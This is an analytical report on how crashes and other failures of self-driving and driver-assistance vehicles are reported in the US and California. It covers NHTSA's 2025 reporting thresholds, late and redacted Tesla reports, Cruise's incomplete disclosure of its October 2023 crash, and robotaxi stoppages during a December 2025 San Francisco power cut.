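The cyclist's case counts as a crash because the wheel bent. The definition requires damage, injury or death, or an allegation of one of them. If the wheel had stayed straight and the cyclist had made no complaint, neither version would have required the company to report that its car had hit a person, though a cautious company might have reported it anyway. When commenters raised concerns about the definition in 2026, NHTSA kept it, saying it was meant to be broad and objective so that companies would have fewer judgment calls. The definition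 is objective, but it leaves out an event that most people would want a regulator to know about.

Suppose instead that no vehicle touches the bicycle, but the cyclist wobbles, the robotaxi brakes and another car hits the robotaxi from behind. In 2021 the robotaxi company had one day to report this crash if anyone alleged that the cyclist had influenced the driving, and the same was true for a Level 2 car. Now the robotaxi company must report it only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the crash is serious in some other way. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car must report it only if someone dies or goes to hospital, or an air bag inflates.

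If an ADS had been driving the car that hit the guardrail, the company would still have five days to report it.

### Why a new threshold breaks the trend

A robotaxi company can now report fewer crashes to NHTSA without driving any more safely. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, and in 30 of them another driver hits the robotaxi lightly and does less than $1,000 of damage. The 2025 rules don't require the company to report those 30, so its reports fall to 70. If the fleet then doubles its mileage and is exactly as safe as before, it will report 140 crashes. An analyst who compares that with the original 100 will find 40% more crashes on twice the miles and conclude that the crash rate has fallen by 30%, although it hasn't changed.

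The size of this false improvement differs between companies. Most of the real contacts in the 2020 Waymo study were rear-end hits by other vehicles. A company with that pattern will probably see its report count drop much more than one whose cars tend to run into things. For Level 2 manufacturers, tow-away crashes drop out of the count instead. Report counts also fall because companies no longer have to file duplicates.

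NHTSA publishes separate data files for the periods before and after June 16, 2025, and analysts should be careful when combining them. It also changed how its charts identify ADS crashes, from whether the vehicle had an ADS to which type of system was engaged. In 2026, NHTSA declined to shorten the 30-second window, partly because a significant change might make trends hard to compare with earlier versions. Its 2025 threshold changes cause the same difficulty.

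Analysts can still track the kinds of crash that companies have had to report under every version of the reporting rules, such as those in which someone died, someone went to hospital or an air bag inflated. Small crashes are harder to compare before and after the 2025 change. Before 2025, the cost of the damage did not affect whether a company had to report a crash, so older reports may not include an estimate.

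California's collision records have a similar break in April 2026, when the state replaced Form OL 316 with the federal format. Companies will no longer have to report some of the scrapes that the old form covered, but the DMV will receive crash reports from commercial services for the first time. The state's total could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The dispute over the 2025 changes

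The industry had wanted some of these changes from the start. In November 2021, Auto Innovators (2021) suggested replacing the one-day and ten-day reports with a single five-day report, and NHTSA eventually agreed. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It added that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a fair argument for the longer deadline, but it relies partly on companies volunteering bad news, which companies with something to hide are the least likely to do.

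NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes because, after reading thousands of reports, it concluded that "fender bender" incidents were less likely to provide useful information than the crashes it still covers. Duplicate reports had added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA now estimates that the paperwork takes all companies together 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier version of the reporting requirements.

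The change may cause NHTSA to miss early signs of trouble. If other drivers keep bumping into self-driving cars that are stationary or slowing, the cars may be braking in ways that people don't expect. Nobody could tell this from one collision that caused $400 of damage, but thirty of them at similar junctions might reveal the pattern before anyone was hurt. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. It expects to learn of such problems from the more serious crashes, consumer complaints and news reports, but it may learn of them later.

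Dropping Level 2 tow-aways is harder to justify as a way to remove clutter, because a crash that disables a car is not minor. NHTSA explains that ADSs need closer oversight because they have more control over the vehicle. That is a good reason for stricter rules on ADSs, but it does not show that Level 2 tow-aways had stopped being informative.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, also worries that NHTSA is missing important information. It supported renewing the order and did not object to the new thresholds, but it criticized older rules that let companies report only the crashes they learn about and ask to redact their accounts of them. In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% said self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardize safety.

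In its 2026 comments, the industry group Auto Innovators asked NHTSA to cut the order further by ending Level 2 reporting, dropping ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and shortening the 30-second window to five seconds. It argued that NHTSA underestimates the work because manufacturers must check every crash they hear about, including those they don't have to report. To indicate the volume, it cited an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year that NHTSA received from 2018 to 2022 under an older reporting scheme, many of them unrelated to driver assistance. The burden will probably grow, since roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with Level 2 steering and speed control. NHTSA rejected the proposals and replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

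NHTSA is in the best position to know which reports were useful, but in its 2026 notice it did not count how many investigations had begun with each type. Outsiders therefore can't tell how useful the reports it no longer requires were. NHTSA could check its judgment by counting how many of the minor crashes reported before June 2025 involved a fault that later led to a recall.

### Where the order stands now

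According to Sidley, people publicly speculated in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept it, but to collect the crash reports the agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal requests for information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer such a request unless it has a valid OMB number. OMB had last approved the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate that approval for another three years, with the 2025 rules unchanged.

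In the same request, NHTSA estimated that companies would report 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year. The ADS figure is nearly six times the California State Assembly paper's count for the year before June 2026. NHTSA may be allowing for rapid growth, or its estimate may be too high.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106. NHTSA would normally publish a proposal and invite comments before making a regulation, and Auto Innovators argues that a scheme covering most new cars should go through that process. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of this work, so later records may again be hard to compare with earlier ones.

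California will keep the federal format even if the federal reporting duty ends, but the California DMV memo on the new rules refers specifically to the June 2025 version, so state and federal requirements could differ if NHTSA changes its thresholds again. Federal limits on state reporting would threaten California's records more. Auto Innovators wants a national system that prohibits separate state and local requirements, and NHTSA says one of its aims is to replace a "patchwork" of state laws.

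Other countries can require reports without giving the public a comparable record. Auto Innovators took its five-second proposal from UN Regulation 171, a rule on driver assistance that applies in the EU. The rule requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approves its vehicles of any "safety-critical occurrence" as soon as practical after learning of it, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. It does not require the manufacturer to inform the public. The UK and China do not appear to publish crash-by-crash files like NHTSA's either.

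## Incidents that go unreported or are reported incompletely

Even when the rules clearly require a report, the public may learn little about a crash. The company may not know that the crash happened, or may report it months late. It may ask NHTSA to redact the account it submitted, or it may leave out the most important fact. These problems need different remedies. A higher fine, for example, may deter a company from hiding a crash, but a company that doesn't know about a crash still can't report it.

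### Crashes the company never hears about

A robotaxi company owns its cars and monitors them remotely, so it usually finds out quickly when one crashes. A manufacturer of Level 2 cars sells them to the public and learns of a crash if the car sends data over the mobile network (telematics) or if somebody reports it, typically a customer making a claim.

In April 2024, NHTSA published its findings from a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a Tesla can send crash data only if it has a mobile signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off a safety device such as an air bag or seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on for which the cars had not transmitted data, and concluded that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot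 crash, or even every severe one.

NHTSA added that air bags inflated in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021. That figure covers all kinds of cars, so it is not the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detects. The share Tesla detects could be higher, because a seat-belt tensioner can fire without an air bag and because drivers use Autopilot largely on fast roads, where crashes tend to be more violent. It could also be lower, because some cars have no signal. NHTSA did not estimate it.

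Many of the crashes that Tesla's link misses are too minor to be reportable under the SGO. The important gap is among crashes that meet the reporting thresholds without triggering a safety device, such as a moderate impact that sends an elderly passenger to hospital. Before June 2025, this gap also included many crashes in which a car needed a tow. NHTSA no longer requires reports of Level 2 tow-aways, so the crashes that Tesla must report probably now match more closely the ones its cars detect.

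Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. This can make a company with a good data link look dangerous by comparison. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. One detects 70 of them through its data link, while the other learns of 15 from customers. The second manufacturer will appear almost five times safer.

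*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert believes Teslas also drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other make. But NHTSA judged that Tesla's data link did not fully explain why its reports differed from those of other manufacturers.

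NHTSA worked around the missing data by closely examining the crashes it knew about. In 109 crashes in which a Tesla had hit something in its path, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA could conclude from this that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, even though it did not know how many other crashes had gone unreported.

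A manufacturer can also collect data from its cars without using it to find crashes. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, both involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford already had programmes that collected data to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not set them up to send crash data.

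Ford did not have to report the two crashes until it had notice of them. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can receive data from its cars, or monitor their performance, to find and report crashes. This would stop manufacturers from using the data only for their own purposes. But it would also give them a reason not to build data links, unless NHTSA required the links too.

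NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's newer Level 2 system. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with the system on. NHTSA believes that Tesla may therefore have underreported such crashes for part of the period.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many reportable crashes go unreported across the industry. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* accuses many companies of having "drastically underreported crashes", but gives no figure.

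Robotaxi operators have far better information, but they too may need people to tell them about injuries. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi carrying two passengers in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. One passenger said they had sought medical care. The car's sensors could record the jolt, but Tesla needed the passenger to report the medical care.

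### Reports that arrive months late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

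NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that October, lists 123 reports that may have been late. The agency asked when Tesla had first heard of each crash, whether faulty communication parts in the cars had delayed the data, and whether Tesla had finished searching its backlog for other crashes. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had learned of from a news article. According to the article's headline, Tesla had blamed that crash on a drunk driver.

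Tesla sent its first response on November 21, 2025, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the rules. Tesla may have met the deadline even for a crash that took months to appear in its data, because it had no notice of the crash until then. The delay would be harder to excuse if its staff already had the information and didn't act on it.

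Late reports can delay the search for a defect. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility includes a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The day after filing the report, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or similar conditions are impairing the cameras. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. These dates suggest that late reporting could delay a fix, though they don't prove that the report prompted the update. Another crash in the same investigation is on NHTSA's list of 123 possibly late reports.

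Late reporting also distorts trends. An analyst who groups crashes by report date will see a sudden increase when a company files a backlog, even if its cars have not become more dangerous. Grouping crashes by the date they happened avoids this, but the most recent months will look too safe until the late reports arrive.

### What the public can read

NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold three items from the public: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, which is the company's written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three, so the redactions mainly affect outsiders. In its Autopilot investigation, it relied primarily on Tesla's narratives, along with some videos and data logs, to analyse 510 crashes.

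According to Lambert, Tesla has blacked out the narratives in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports and the other two items in nearly all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out essentially none of their narratives.

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only ADS operator to black out its crash narratives completely, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. That month it released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives. Electrek concluded that the ADS had not been at fault in most of the crashes, so Tesla had been withholding evidence in its own favour.

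The narratives also revealed that a remote driver had been controlling the car in at least two of the crashes, both in Austin, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported. In July 2025, a robotaxi's ADS failed to move the car forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb, according to Electrek (2026). Without the narrative, a reader would probably have blamed the software for the remote driver's mistake, and would have had no reason to ask whether remote driving was safe.

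Tesla's later robotaxi reports are also readable. In its report on a Houston crash that became public in July 2026, Tesla listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" for the first time. The remote driver had driven the car onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Tesla's narratives can still be much shorter than Waymo's. The published account of the Dallas pothole incident is three sentences long. Waymo wrote three paragraphs about a July 2026 crash in Las Vegas, which are reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. Waymo explained that its car was slowing for a stop sign with its turn signal on when an SUV approached from behind, hit the car, struck a utility pole and then rolled back into the car. It also stated that the ADS was driving,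 and gave the direction of travel, the points of contact and the reason Waymo had to report the crash. The public copy omits the exact date and the street names. The Las Vegas crash was more complicated, which explains some of the difference in length. Even so, a reader can reconstruct that crash fairly well, but can't tell from Tesla's account whether the pothole was visible or whether the car slowed down.

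The missing Level 2 narratives matter most when a crash is serious and hard to explain. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and that the cars were at 0 mph, but the explanation is blacked out. A car might stop because its software misread the road, the driver braked or the driver stopped responding. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and the public can't tell which one occurred.

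The public can identify these crashes only because journalists at Electrek matched Tesla's reports to local news. They convert the time in each report to local time and compare it with the time the police gave, then check the city, the vehicle and whether someone died. This method can identify a crash but not its cause. It works best for fatal crashes, which local newspapers usually cover.

European drivers face similar secrecy. According to Popa, the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171 but withheld its safety review at Tesla's request.

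Tesla made its general case for confidentiality in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), when it responded to the inquiry into late reports. It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own software, vehicles and investigations, and that hostile people could use it to smear the brand. It also cited a 2019 Supreme Court decision under which commercial information counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

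The argument is somewhat persuasive for the material in that response, which described how Tesla's cars transmit data and how its staff find and investigate crashes. Software versions are also plausibly trade secrets, because a rival could use them to track how quickly Tesla fixes a fault. The argument is much weaker for an account of a crash on a public road, which any bystander could have watched. Other large manufacturers publish these accounts, and Tesla now publishes them for its robotaxis. Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep such details confidential. NHTSA could require a short public account of what each vehicle did and still let companies black out technical details.

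### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise, GM's self-driving company, reported its most serious crash promptly but left out the worst part. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her.

The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as Fortune (2024) reported. Pulling over makes sense after a light side impact because it clears the lane, but the woman was trapped under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her. The car had detected a person before it stopped, but moved again without determining where she was.

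The next day, Cruise shared a video of the crash with NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office, among others. Accounts differ on what officials saw. According to Luu's summary of a later report on the crash, the California DMV said Cruise showed it only part of the video, without the dragging, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

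According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video but internet problems had cut it short. Yet in early messages to some regulators, Cruise wrote only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Its first written report to NHTSA also omitted that the car had dragged her. Internet problems don't explain why nobody at Cruise told the officials about the dragging.

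Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's 195-page report, published in January 2024, found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had meant to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm did criticize "poor leadership", mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm also found that Cruise had shown "a fundamental misapprehension" of its obligations to them, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, although the firm was willing to criticize Cruise.

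By then Cruise had paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers had resigned. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. The table separates the consequences of the software's mistake from those of the company's reporting.

| When | Who acted | What they did | Which failure it concerned |
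|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Both |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash | Software |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Imposed a penalty of $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000 | Reporting |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Reached a settlement in which Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million | Reporting |
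| November 2024 | Justice Department | Agreed to defer prosecution after Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 | Reporting |

All three financial penalties concerned what Cruise had told officials, but the crash alone might have destroyed the company. The DMV had also judged the cars unsafe, and it had taken away Pony.ai's permit after that company's 2021 crash. Cruise might therefore have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything on the first day. Full disclosure would still have given it a better chance of regaining them, because regulators must rely on a company's own account when they decide whether it has fixed a problem.

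Cruise never regained its driverless permits. According to the California State Assembly paper, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and now uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver assistance system for private cars.

The incomplete account also exposed other people to risk. For the three weeks before the suspension, Cruise's other driverless cars stayed on the road, presumably with the same instructions for what to do after a collision. If the DMV had known on October 3 about the dragging, it could have asked at once whether another car might do the same.

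Omissions like this are hard to find in crash statistics. Cruise reported a collision, so anyone counting reports would have found nothing missing, and a fine for late filing would not have applied. Regulators can detect such an omission only by comparing the company's account with other evidence, such as the full video. They could reduce the risk by requiring companies to hand over all recordings from before, during and after any serious crash, rather than play them in a meeting.

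### Whether news reports can fill the gaps

Journalists uncovered some of the missing information about Tesla. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a collection of news stories could usefully substitute for mandatory reports. It compared monthly counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from media reports, with the collisions that companies had to report to the California DMV. The comparison used 75 incidents, described in 565 reports, that the database classes as involving autonomous vehicles.

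The monthly counts in the two records showed little relationship. Over what the researchers describe as 85 months, the database listed between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV listed up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the counts rise and fall together perfectly. News often appears late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

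Abraham and colleagues also tested whether both records would lead a regulator to the same view of the problem. Borrowing from the way health agencies track epidemics, they defined six phases, including "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They then used the same rules to assign each month to a phase, once from the news data and once from the DMV's. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is therefore:

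(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The researchers used an algorithm to look for turning points, where the typical monthly count changed. It found five in the DMV's data and three in the news data. Only two of the DMV's five, in February 2021 and November 2024, also appeared in the news data; those in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 did not.

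These results are good evidence against using news counts to follow trends, but the exact figures deserve less weight. The researchers give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. They also give the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22 collisions but state that every month had at least one. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months. The phases could not match in those months, so the low kappa partly reflects how few incidents the database contains.

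The two sources also cover different populations. The DMV's reports cover self-driving cars in California, whereas the database includes incidents in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The researchers seem to have removed the Tesla cases only for a later part of the study. Some of the discrepancy would therefore remain even if journalists covered every crash.

Abraham and colleagues treat the DMV's record as the closest available approximation to the truth. For test cars, it was far more complete than the news, but before April 2026 companies did not have to send the DMV crash reports for their commercial services. The California State Assembly paper notes that the DMV received crash data from these services anyway, but does not say how complete the data was. As Waymo moved more of its driving into commercial service, the DMV's record may have become a less reliable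 standard.

The researchers are more optimistic about having experts read accounts of incidents than about counting incidents. From the database, they picked three events that had changed the level of risk in California: Waymo's earliest incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after the October 2023 crash. But they already knew the industry's history when they chose them. In a fairer test, experts would try to identify such changes as they happen.

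Journalists are probably best at finding the most serious crashes, but the study did not test whether they find them. Ford learned of a death from social media, and NHTSA used a news article to question Tesla about four others. A regulator could routinely compare the companies' reports with a list of serious crashes from news, police and hospital records.

With two such lists, it could also estimate how many crashes are missing from both. Suppose a company reports 80 serious crashes, including 16 of the 20 on the outside list. It has then reported 80% of the crashes that outsiders found. If it also reported 80% of the crashes that outsiders missed, its 80 reports are 80% of the total, which must be about 100. Health researchers call this method capture–recapture. It would probably overstate the share of crashes that companies report, because they are more likely to hear of a crash that has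 been in the news. For Tesla's Level 2 cars, outsiders would also have to match the lists without narratives, as Lambert is now doing one fatal crash at a time.

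## Failures that cause no crash

Even a complete crash record would leave out most of the trouble that driverless cars caused in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, because the cars usually hit nothing. They stopped in traffic or got in the way of fire crews, then drove on or waited for someone to move them. A failure leads to a crash only if somebody or something is in the way. For example, a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus won't hit a child if none is crossing. If one failure in 1,000 ends in a crash, a fleet can fail hundreds of times before one appears in the crash data.

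Developers also design self-driving cars to stop when a failure means the ADS can't safely continue. This stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition", is meant to make a crash less likely. It is usually better than driving on, but stopping in a traffic lane shifts some of the risk to other people. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the company doesn't have to file a crash report, because there was no impact.

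### How San Francisco counted the incidents

Companies did not have to report or track these incidents, so San Francisco relied on what people happened to notice. It collected emergency calls and accounts from firefighters, transit operators and other city workers, and social media posts revealed more incidents. The city logged almost 600 incidents from June 2022 to June 2023, including unexpected stops, erratic driving and traffic violations (San Francisco, 2023). The number rose sharply from March 2023.

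By August 7, 2023, fire department staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. Some cars blocked fire stations, so crews had to come from farther away. Others forced fire engines to back out or go around the block, drove unpredictably into emergency scenes, or touched or nearly touched firefighters and their equipment. The fire chief said a fire can double in size in a minute, and the city said one train blocked for 15 minutes can disrupt the transit system for hours.

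The city thought its counts were far too low. According to a January 2023 city letter quoted by the California State Assembly, most reports came late at night, when few people were around to see a stopped car, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911. The letter also said incidents were concentrated downtown and on streets with transit service. That may be partly because more people, including bus drivers, were there to report them.

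The log is good evidence that the problem was common, but it can't show whether the cars were getting worse. Driverless passenger services in California drove fewer than 10,000 miles per quarter before December 2022 and more than 672,000 between June and August 2023, according to *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides which companies may carry passengers. With so much more driving, total incidents could have multiplied even if the cars had fewer incidents per mile. Some stops also weren't the software's fault, since activists in 2023 immobilized cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

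At a CPUC meeting in August 2023, Waymo reported a much smaller count of 58 "vehicle retrieval events", which took an average of 10 minutes to resolve. San Francisco replied that retrievals were only a small part of the problem, because Waymo could often get a car moving without sending anyone. It was also unclear whether Waymo measured the 10 minutes from when the car stopped or from when staff decided to fetch it. The fire chief described cars interfering with emergency scenes for 30 minutes while remote staff made suggestions. The city's count doesn't contradict Waymo's, because it covered many kinds of interference and included Cruise's cars as well as Waymo's.

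The dispute continued when the CPUC wrote new reporting rules. Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve in person. They argued that a minimal risk condition is a required safety feature and doesn't always indicate a problem. The city thought reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if some calls were harmless. The companies were right that a cautious stop can be good driving, but a count limited to retrievals would leave out a car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then drives away.

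In November 2024, the CPUC broadly defined a "stoppage event" as one in which a car stops, can't proceed without outside help and stays there for a set time. Outside help includes remote assistance, so a stoppage can count even if no retrieval crew is needed. Waiting at a red light or yielding to another road user doesn't count. Companies must describe each stoppage of two minutes or more during passenger service, including whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a transit vehicle or emergency crews. They also report monthly fleet-wide figures on stoppages of at least 30 seconds.

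### The December 2025 power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the CPUC that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. The car waits at the junction until it gets an answer, which usually comes promptly.

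Some signals were out by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Remote assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

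Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo warned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received, so the total is a poor measure of how many cars were stuck at dark signals. It also leaves out shorter waits, which can still hold up traffic at a busy junction.

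Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars themselves, but the city's trouble went beyond those cases. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Many cars stopped because they ran similar software, met the same unusual conditions and depended on the same remote staff. Human drivers also struggle when traffic signals fail, but each decides separately when to go. A robotaxi fleet can share a bottleneck that causes no trouble on a normal day.

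An invented example shows how quickly such a bottleneck can form. Suppose 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 80 requests a minute. Normally each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, so the team receives 20 requests a minute and answers them promptly. In a blackout, each car asks after every four minutes of driving, so the fleet would send 200 requests a minute if none had to wait. The queue grows until about 480 cars are stopped, each waiting about six minutes. It then stops growing because the 320 cars still moving send only as many requests as the team can answer.

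If the cars in this example needed help 60% less often, the queue would disappear. Waymo took a similar approach after the power cut. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. These are sensible fixes for the next blackout, but a similar queue could form for another reason, such as a faulty map that makes many cars request help at once. A broader test would check what the fleet does when its remote team can't keep up, whatever the cause.

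New state rules address part of the communication problem. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to the California DMV. In a blackout, however, those cars would still have to get through the dark junctions.

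### What an average per mile hides

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Spread over that period, the 1,593 long stops would average one per 38,600 miles, or fewer than two a day. A city could easily cope with that, but 1,593 stops in eleven hours can block streets across a large area and overwhelm the people who are supposed to clear them.

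A per-mile rate treats each failure as separate, but the harm from a stopped car depends on how many others have stopped nearby. Drivers may have a way around one blocked junction but none once ten are blocked. A regulator should therefore also ask for the largest number of cars stopped at once and the longest wait for help, because a company with an excellent average could still do badly on both.

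The public has the figures for the power cut only because Waymo chose to release them. Three weeks after the power cut, the company would not tell regulators in public how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the total on January 30 but maintained that the fleet-wide stoppage data in its quarterly reports is confidential. CPUC (2025) had required Waymo to file such data long before the power cut, with the report for the first quarter of 2025 due by May 16 of that year.

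### Hard braking

A car that brakes sharply for no good reason and jolts its passengers also leaves no crash record unless somebody hits it. A driver following closely may hit it from behind, a common type of crash for self-driving cars, and a reader of the report may simply blame that driver. Investigators need to know why the car braked to judge the ADS's part in the crash.

NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard when they shouldn't have, in several cases leading to rear-end crashes. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall to correct the braking miscalculations, according to the California State Assembly. The crashes helped expose the fault, but a regulator would need data on the braking itself to count how often cars braked the same way with nobody close behind.

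### What California measures now

California's 2026 rules require companies to report four things whether or not there is a crash. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test cars, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial services and other deployed cars.

| Metric | Definition | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
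|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | In driverless operation, a stop in an active lane of a public road after which the car can't continue driving itself and someone must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failure | A takeover by the person in the driver's seat in response to a malfunction, in the ADS or another vehicle system, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
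| Braking event | Braking by the ADS, on public roads where the limit is at least 35 mph, that slows the car by 3 m/s or more and keeps its deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or longer | Monthly | Monthly | No regular reports, but a company first applying for a permit must submit the previous 12 months' events |
| Miles travelled | Miles each car drove in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

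Under the California DMV's timetable, companies had to start filing the monthly reports in August 2026 and the quarterly ones in September.

For each immobilization, companies must report the place, the time and how long the car was stopped, though manufacturers of privately owned cars can leave out the place and time. Companies must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. San Francisco had welcomed such details in its comments on the draft rules.

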